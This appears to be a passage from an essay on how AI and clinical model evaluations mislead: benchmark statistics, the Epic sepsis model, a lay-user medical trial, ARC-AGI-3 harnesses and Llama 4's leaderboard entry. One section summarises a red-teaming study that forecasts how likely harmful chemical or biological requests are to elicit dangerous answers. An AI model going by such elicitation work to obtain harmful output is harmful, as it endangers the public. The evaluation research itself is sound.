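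Unequal practice also helps explain why benchmarks rank the same models differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks ordered a pair of models differently about 24% of the time. After equal practice, the average rose to 0.76, and the rate of disagreement fell to about 12%.

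Two of that study's three authors also worked on the earlier one, but a separate group in Munich has reached similar results. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, for mathematical reasoning. In published results these beat the model they started from by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel gave all of them, including the starting model, a short course of training on the benchmark's own format. It used one question with its answer, then the rest of the questions without answers, rewarding each model for agreeing with its own most common response. Most of the gap disappeared. Models that trained on only half of the questions did almost as well on the other half, which suggests that the training did not raise scores merely by exposing models to the test questions.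 At least one group of fine-tuned models, those trained on the outputs of the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead.

Whether to use the ranking after equal practice depends on how the model will be used. A clinic that will use a model exactly as sold benefits from whatever practice the model has had, so it should use the unadjusted ranking. A hospital group that plans to train a model further on its own records should use the adjusted ranking, because its own training will remove much of the head start. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between a model's performance out of the box and what it could achieve after adaptation. None of these studies covers the leading commercial systems, which outsiders generally can't retrain in the same way, so nobody outside the companies knows how much of their lead comes from practice.

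### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

The margin of 2.4 points around the health assistant's 92% is about twice the standard error, which the usual formula puts at √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or about 1.2 percentage points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), a report from the US standards agency, shows that the right margin depends on which kind of accuracy is meant. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that could have been in the test.

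Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Suppose that on a 500-question benchmark the assistant always gets 440 questions right and 20 wrong, and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is 92%. Only those 40 questions can change the score between runs, so the standard error of a single run is about 0.6 points, half what the usual formula gives. Averaging ten runs reduces it to about 0.2 points, and with enough runs the engineers would know the benchmark accuracy almost exactly.

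Repeated runs help much less with generalised accuracy, because a different 500 questions might have included more hard ones. Here the usual 1.2 points is correct for one run, and ten runs reduce it only to about 1.1. To reduce it much further, the engineers have to write more questions.

NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The engineers' two versions would be such a pair if the newer one fixed 55 mistakes and made 40 new ones. If each version always gives the same answers, the newer one is better on these 500 questions by exactly 3 points. Across all similar questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to 6.8 points, so the older version might be better. If the newer version had instead fixed 20 mistakes and made 5 new ones, its lead on the 500 questions would still be 3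 points, but the interval would run from about 1.1 to 4.9.

Keller and colleagues also analysed 22 models on three benchmarks with a statistical method that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, much like the skill and difficulty in the ImageNet example. The method gives narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but requires more assumptions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the difficulty question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. This is a problem for people who interpret scores by a test's intended difficulty, because a model that does well on questions marked "expert" may do no better on those marked "undergraduate".

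Even generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the test. The top program on the original ImageNet test had a 95% interval of 82.5% to 83.2%, but it scored 72.2% on a second set of photographs, which Recht and colleagues had chosen to be as similar to the originals as they could manage. The interval allowed for chance in which photographs were drawn from one pool, but the second set came from a different pool.

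### What 500 clean answers can show

Suppose doctors re-mark the assistant's 500 answers and find none of them dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one dangerous answer more than 95% of the time, so 0.6% is the 95% upper bound. That is about 6,000 dangerous answers per million, six times the manager's limit of 1 in 1,000. An assistant exactly at the limit would give no dangerous answers in the test about 61% of the time, and one at twice the limit would do so 37% of the time.

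For rare events, the upper bound after n clean trials is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 answers, none of them dangerous. If one is dangerous, it needs about 4,700 answers in total. A limit of 1 in 100,000, which could make sense if a mistake might kill someone, requires about 300,000 clean trials. If a doctor takes three minutes to mark each answer, marking them all takes 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

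These numbers hold only if the trials are independent and representative. If the engineers wrote 100 questions and paraphrased each of them five ways, and the assistant treats paraphrases alike, they effectively have about 100 trials and the upper bound is 3%. If they left out the kind of question that draws dangerous answers, the bound doesn't apply to the public, however many trials they run. The doctors marking the answers also have to catch every dangerous one. If they miss half, the engineers need twice as many trials.

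Limits for separate groups make the job harder still. In the earlier example, 2% of questions were about children's doses, so the company would have to draw 150,000 ordinary questions to get 3,000 about children's doses. It would do better to collect questions about children's doses separately and report their failure rate on its own.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When so many trials cost too much, a company might try to predict rare failures from a smaller test. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, propose a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate each question's "elicitation probability", which is how likely it is to produce the bad behaviour, instead of only checking whether the model misbehaves on one try. A question that gets a dangerous answer 3 times in 1,000 would almost always look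 safe on a single try.

Jones and colleagues then look at how this probability grows among the worst questions. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the worst 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 1%. The negative logarithm of the probability has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, about two thirds of its earlier value. They found that it tends to keep shrinking by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of questions. The next values would then be about 3.1 and 2.0, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% for the worst 1 in 10,000 questions and 13% for the worst 1 in 100,000. In practice, they fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

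In one set of experiments, researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and tried to predict how likely the worst request was to succeed. When they used 900 requests to make a forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of test sizes, starting from 100 requests, the figure was 72%. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake, and it happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

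But the average error across those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Many of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, where the absolute difference was small. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, they predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

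A regulator can't use a forecast as a bound if it may be wrong by a factor of ten. If the forecast is 1 dangerous answer in 3,000, the true rate could be 1 in 300, which is over the limit. The method also assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same source, but people who want dangerous information will change their requests when the first ones fail. I think the method is best used as an early warning. A company could find the questions closest to producing a dangerous answer and fix the model before any user gets one.

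### Weighting refusals by how often people ask

Safety benchmarks often report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. As with the children's doses, an overall rate depends on how many requests of each kind the test contains. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on simple pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. They suggest a correction for each category of harm:

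calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category.

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, taking refusal rates from a safety benchmark and the frequency of each kind of request from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their printed results don't follow from the formula. In this table the last three columns are per million requests:

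| Category | Refusal rate | Real requests | Result printed by Yu and colleagues | Result from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | about 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | about 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | about 11,500 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | about 1,200 | 9,014 |

The printed result for violence can't be right, because it implies that the model answers 11,500 violent requests out of only 7,900. Both printed results match the formula if the request frequencies for violence and sexual content are swapped, so someone probably mixed up two rows. The table alone doesn't show whether the mistake is in the frequencies or the results. The mistake matters to anyone who acts on the results, because the printed results make violence look like the bigger problem by a factor of nearly ten, while applying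 the formula to the printed frequencies makes sexual content the bigger problem by a factor of about six.

The main point holds despite the mistake. All four refusal rates are above 80%, but by the formula the model would answer about 800 times as many sexual requests as requests about self-harm. The overall refusal rate would be about 90% if the test weighted the four categories equally, but about 85% if it weighted them by how often people make each kind of request.

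The result is still not a rate of harm. It assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's, which nobody has shown, and it counts an answer about self-harm the same as a sexual story. A company would have to multiply each frequency by an estimate of the harm that kind of answer does before it could use the release rule.

### A pass mark used as a ranking

The reverse error is to rank people with a test built to show whether they reach a certain level. American residency programmes, which train new doctors in a specialty, did this for years with Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, a test of basic medical science that students usually take partway through medical school. Licensing boards only need to know who passed, but the examiners also reported a three-digit score, which the programmes used to sort applicants.

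By the end of this period the pass mark was 194 and the average score was around 230. The standard error of measurement was roughly 6 points, so a student's score would typically vary by about that much between sittings. That is precise enough for licensing, since a score of 230 is six standard errors above the pass mark, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good students. The difference between two scores has a standard error of √2 × 6, or about 8.5 points, so two students with equal knowledge would score 10 or more points apart about a quarter of the time. A programme that preferred a 240 to a 230 was often relying on luck. It was also assuming that the student who knew more biochemistry would make the better surgeon, which the licensing boards had never needed to show.

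In February 2020 the organisations that run the exam announced that they would report only a pass or a fail, partly because residency programmes were putting too much weight on the score. The change took effect in January 2022. About 93% of students at US schools awarding the MD degree passed at their first attempt that year, down from about 96% in 2021. Students may have studied less once they only needed to pass, but the organisations also raised the pass mark to 196 on the day of the change, which could have contributed too.

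Residency programmes still had far more applications than they could read closely, so many turned to Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, a later exam in the same series that kept its three-digit score. Its questions are closer to a resident's daily work, so it is a more sensible basis for comparing applicants. But it is also a licensing exam, and small differences between its scores have the same problem.

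## Test conditions that differ from conditions of use

A residency programme that compares applicants on Step 2 at least knows that the person who sat the exam is the person who will turn up for work. Buyers of AI systems often can't be sure they are getting the system that was tested, because the software around the model may be different. Their patients may also differ from those in the developer's data, and the people typing the questions may leave out details that an exam question would include. Any of these differences can make a score misleading, even if the testers made no mistakes.

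### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the chances of survival, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released a model to predict sepsis. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 using the patient's electronic record, and the hospital can have it alert staff when the score reaches a chosen threshold. The model is a fairly simple statistical formula, much older in design than a language model, but several research teams have checked the developer's figures against hospital records.

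Epic built its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

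*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. This was an external validation, in which people who did not build a system retest it on cases from the place where it will be used. The model's area under the curve was 0.63.

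That figure only describes how well the model ranks patients, and a hospital also needs to know how the model performs at its alert threshold. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 had not received timely antibiotics. If those are the patients an alert could have helped, staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one.

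In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the research, explains that Epic and his team defined sepsis differently. He does not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used national surveillance criteria and clinical signs. Epic's figure therefore measures how well the model identifies patients whom doctors go on to treat for sepsis, but hospitals buy the model to find patients whom doctors would otherwise miss or treat late.

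### Data from after a doctor suspects sepsis

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders a blood test and antibiotics, both of which go into the patient's record. The model counts antibiotics as a sign of risk, so its score jumps at 2:15. At 3:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who looks only at the score and the criteria will count this as a correct prediction made 45 minutes early, although the doctor already suspected sepsis and the score mostly reflected her suspicion.

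Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage. They measured its effect by scoring the Epic model three times on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, each time with a different cut-off for which predictions counted. In 85% of the sepsis cases, signs of treatment, such as orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, came before the patient met the formal criteria.

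| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 4.9% of all the patients had sepsis, so an alert in the last row was right about as often as if the hospital had picked patients at random. The top row is calculated correctly and could be useful to an administrator who wants to count sepsis cases after the fact, but a nurse on the ward can learn almost nothing from it about whether to act on an alert.

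Leakage may not explain the whole drop. An earlier cut-off also gives the model fewer laboratory results, so even a model that did not rely on anyone's suspicions would lose some accuracy. Whatever the cause, the nurse is no better off, because she has to act on what the record contains at the time.

Results have also varied from hospital to hospital. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a later evaluation in which the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. The top of that range matches the best figure Epic reported, so a hospital that relied on Epic's figures might have got the performance it expected, but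 only by luck. Differences in patient mix explain some of the variation, and analysts can sometimes correct for them, but not for a definition of sepsis that includes the doctor's own response.

### The people who use the model

Even if the health assistant's 500 test questions covered every illness the public might ask about, they would still differ from patients' questions. The engineers who wrote them knew which symptoms matter and included them, but patients often don't know to mention those symptoms.

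In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of how much difference this makes. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then gave 1,298 UK adults one or two scenarios each to treat as their own illness, and asked what they would do and which conditions they had in mind.

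Three groups had to consult a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Right course of action, model alone | Named a relevant condition, model alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant |
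| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants themselves did much worse. In every group that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If people using models named a relevant condition in a third of their answers, the control group would have done so in about 47%.

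Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes they had made less often, or not at all, when given the full text. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in nearly the same words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

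More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but participants wrote one down only about a third of the time. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. The conditions that participants listed were relevant 39% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

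The fall from about 95% to about 34% probably makes the problem look worse than it is. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. List length doesn't affect the scores for choosing a course of action, which matters more to a patient. There the models averaged 56.3% alone and the people using them scored somewhat under 44.2%, a serious but much smaller loss. The trial found that models didn't help people choose a course of action, but with 600 answers in each group, it could easily have missed a real improvement of three or four percentage points.

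Bean and colleagues then asked whether a cheaper test would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but their scores did little to predict how well people did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Some scenarios had very few matching questions, which weakens this comparison. Tinnitus had only six, so a single answer changed the score by about 17 percentage points.

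They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, a popular way to make benchmarks more realistic. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they were much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher on choosing a course of action, and no higher on naming conditions.

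All three models are old now. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and the published trial includes no newer models. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. A model that asks better questions would recover some of the symptoms that people leave out, but more medical knowledge alone would not help with this, since knowledge was hardly what these three lacked. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sensibly advises readers to treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration of users, tasks and models. That advice applies even though this trial's results were poor.

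The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. But the difficulty doesn't seem limited to laypeople. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system's help, and another in which a language model barely improved doctors' diagnoses. In both, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help.

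The manager with the 92% is releasing an assistant that people will consult before they decide for themselves what to do, so she needs to test how often they end up doing something dangerous. That depends only partly on the assistant's answers, because a correct answer that a patient misunderstands can do as much harm as a wrong one.

### The software around the model

The harness around a model controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see, and this has a surprisingly large effect on scores in games and long tasks.

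ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

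ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down, so the rest of its reasoning is lost after each move. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. The Standard harness is therefore useful for comparing models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

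The two headline figures also came from different settings for how much reasoning the model does. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. A team that tested only in the Standard harness would conclude that paying for maximum reasoning gains 27.5 points, but in the Provider Adapter it gains only 1.9. A change of harness can therefore undermine even a choice between two settings, which requires only ranking them.

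Some weeks earlier, OpenAI had criticised the benchmark's harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its staff looked into the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that people comparing models should rely on tests with these settings because ChatGPT and its coding product use them.

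OpenAI gains from a harness that triples its score, but it is right that ChatGPT customers will use the model with its memory intact, so the Standard harness understates what the product can do for them. A buyer choosing between companies still has a reason to want the Standard score, because if each company uses its own harness, the buyer can't tell a better model from better memory software. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which seems like the right solution.

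People often repeat a score without saying how it was measured. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including the technology news site itself, compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. It is far ahead of Sol either way, but the mismatched comparison shows a gain of 92 points instead of 55.

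Neither figure measures performance in the harness that a buyer will build. Suppose the company behind the health assistant saves money by keeping only the last few messages of each conversation. A woman who mentions in her first message that she is pregnant may later get advice on painkillers from a model that no longer has that message. A test made of single questions would not reveal the problem. Sometimes the model also changes between test and use. For example, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on a public leaderboard differed from the one it released.

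Small changes in wording can also affect how an agent performs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 test runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail or act differently when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while consistency and robustness improved only a little. The researchers used few benchmarks and call the findings preliminary, but the results suggest that a buyer shouldn't take a higher score as a sign that a model will cope better with conditions the test left out.

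### Ariane 5 flight 501

Rocket engineers have made a similar mistake. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, Europe's new heavy rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight, destroying the four research satellites it carried. A board of inquiry led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software in the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had a good record.

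One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. A larger number would cause an overflow and stop the unit. The designers had protected some conversions against this but left others, including this one, unprotected because they wanted to limit the computer's workload and judged that the number would stay well within range. It did on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different early trajectory and built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast. In a hypothetical case, a number that peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5.

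The backup unit failed first, and the main unit failed in the same way a fraction of a second later because both ran the same software. The main unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the flight computer processed as real measurements. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had never happened, and the rocket broke apart. The routine did nothing useful on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the designers had kept it running into the flight because it had once been needed during an Ariane 4 countdown.

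The inquiry found that nobody had tested the unit under Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The unit's specification didn't include the new trajectory, so its supplier couldn't test for it. Engineers simulated the whole flight with a software imitation in place of the real unit, partly because they considered the unit already qualified. After the crash, investigators ran the unit's software with the trajectory of the lost flight and reproduced the failure, so a test before launch could have caught it.

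More flights of Ariane 4 would have improved its record without making Ariane 5 any safer. But the engineers had an advantage over people who reuse AI scores, because they knew the trajectory had changed, and anyone who looked at the line of code that failed could have worked out how a faster rocket would affect it. A language model has no comparable line of code to inspect. Its developers can list the differences between test and use, but they often can't tell which will matter without trying them.

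### What laboratory tests can still predict

Developers can reasonably defend these tests. Before release there are no real users to observe, and a model that can't recognise a blood clot in the lung from complete notes probably won't recognise it from a vague complaint. Good results also sometimes hold up in use, as they did for Epic's second sepsis model.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates the new version of Epic's model to November 2022. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86 for it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, using predictions the model made while in service. They found an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the original in all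 four systems. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests, the figure fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

Epic had changed the test as well as the model. It had replaced billing codes with a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each health system trained the model further on its own past patients before switching it on. The developer's figures held up after the test conditions were brought much closer to those of use. That is some evidence for testing this way, but it doesn't support scores from a test that still resembles Epic's first one. Wong and colleagues also can't say how the model would have performed without the local training.

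Some of the numbers a hospital would care about still didn't transfer. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also can't reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so with them included, the threshold there caught about 42% of cases instead of 60%. The study may also overstate the model's accuracy, because doctors who saw an alert may have ordered the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. The study didn't examine whether fewer patients died.

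As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 health care organisations using the new model and more than 100 still using the old one. The old model's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across these four health systems, so it may have performed well enough at some hospitals that they had no obvious reason to replace it. A hospital could only know this by checking its own records.

For language models used by the public, the best laboratory evidence in the Oxford trial was the simulated patients' choice of action, which only weakly predicted real people's choices. That evidence might help a team decide which scenarios to worry about first, but it wouldn't justify skipping the test with people. The test with people cost less than one might expect. The 1,298 participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and the researchers collected all the answers in under eight weeks. The doctors'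 and researchers' time would have added a good deal to the cost. For comparison, a single run of GPT-6 Astra through the ARC-AGI-3 games at its maximum setting, in the Standard harness, cost $26,098.

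## Scores that developers optimised before others relied on them

Even a test that matches the conditions of use can give a misleading score if engineers used it to build the product. Keeping the version that scores highest, or training a model to score higher, raises the score, but some of the increase may not reflect a better product. Unlike the engineers, a clinic or regulator that sees only the final percentage doesn't know how heavily the test was used in development.

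### The luck in a best score

Suppose the engineers have ten versions of the health assistant, each of which would answer 92% of all similar questions correctly. They test each version on its own set of 500 questions, so the scores vary independently, with a standard error of 1.2 points, and they keep the version with the highest score. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score will on average be too high by 1.54 × 1.2, or about 1.8 points. The company will then advertise nearly 94% for an assistant whose true accuracy is 92%.

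With 50 versions, the average error rises to about 2.7 points. The choice does the engineers no harm, since all the versions were equally good, but the manager is relying on a score that is too high. The error is usually smaller if all the versions answer the same 500 questions, because an easy set then raises every score together and only the luck that differs between versions can decide the winner.

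Real versions do differ in quality. If their true levels also vary with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the top scorer will on average score about 2.6 points above the mean, and half of that lead will be real. It is still the engineers' best choice. The company can get a fair estimate of its level just by retesting it on new questions, provided nobody uses the new scores to choose between versions.

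### Goodhart's law

Training can inflate a score in ways that testing on new questions won't reveal. Suppose the markers give credit whenever the right illness appears anywhere in the assistant's answer, and the engineers train the assistant to earn as much credit as possible. It will probably learn to list more illnesses. Its score will then rise on the original 500 questions and on any new ones marked the same way, while patients get longer lists and no better advice. Before this training, the score was reasonable evidence of medical knowledge, because versions that knew more medicine tended to earn more marks. Afterwards it is weaker evidence, because the assistant can also earn marks by listing more illnesses.

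This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives in its popular form as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, originally said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it in order to control something. Critics have since applied the idea to the risk models that banks use to satisfy regulators. The popular version is a little too strong, because optimising a score does no harm if the only practical way to raise it is to improve the product. An outsider therefore needs to know whether the developer had an easier way to raise the score.

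A model can raise its score by memorising the answers. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. New questions easily expose memorisation. They also remove the part of a best score that came from luck, but they can't expose a flaw in the marking scheme that a model has learned to exploit. To find that, someone has to judge the answers in a different way. Practice on similar questions can also change how models rank, but it is harder to classify because some of what a model gains may be useful to its buyers.

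The easier a benchmark is for developers to use, the faster its scores lose reliability. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) reviewed how reliable 26 benchmarks are as a basis for real decisions, and they count it as a risk if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. Because a benchmark anyone can download may speed up research, they want to make private only the benchmarks meant to inform decisions outside research.

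### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores. A 100-point lead means voters are expected to prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that developers could download. The announcement, reproduced in Simon Willison's *Llama 4*, gave a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. TechCrunch, quoted in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, reported that Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard, but that the version there seemed to differ from the one widely available to developers. LMArena then added the downloadable version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise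 on standard tests* (2025) reported that it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it submitted, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was customised for human preference. LMArena added that Meta's reading of the rules was not what it expected from a company. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and changed the rules.

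Meta said that it often tries out variants of its models and that it had "optimized for conversationality" in this one, according to AI News. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta executive, rejected the criticism. When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left to found his own company, he told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

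The 1417 was a real measurement, since voters did prefer the experimental version's answers. But developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model, which would have been a problem even without any optimisation. Optimisation separately limited what the score could show. Even if Meta had released the experimental version, its score would have shown mainly that people liked chatting with it, and a company that wanted a model for writing software or checking contracts would have learned little. The drop of 30 places may also be less serious than it sounds because, as The Decoder pointed out, the gaps between scores on the leaderboard are often marginal.

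### How much private testing helps

Singh and colleagues sampled LMArena's head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 and found 27 private Meta variants in the run-up to Llama 4's launch, as well as 10 from Google. A company could test several variants at once and publish only the best score. Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. Koyejo is also an author, so the study isn't independent support for his essay.

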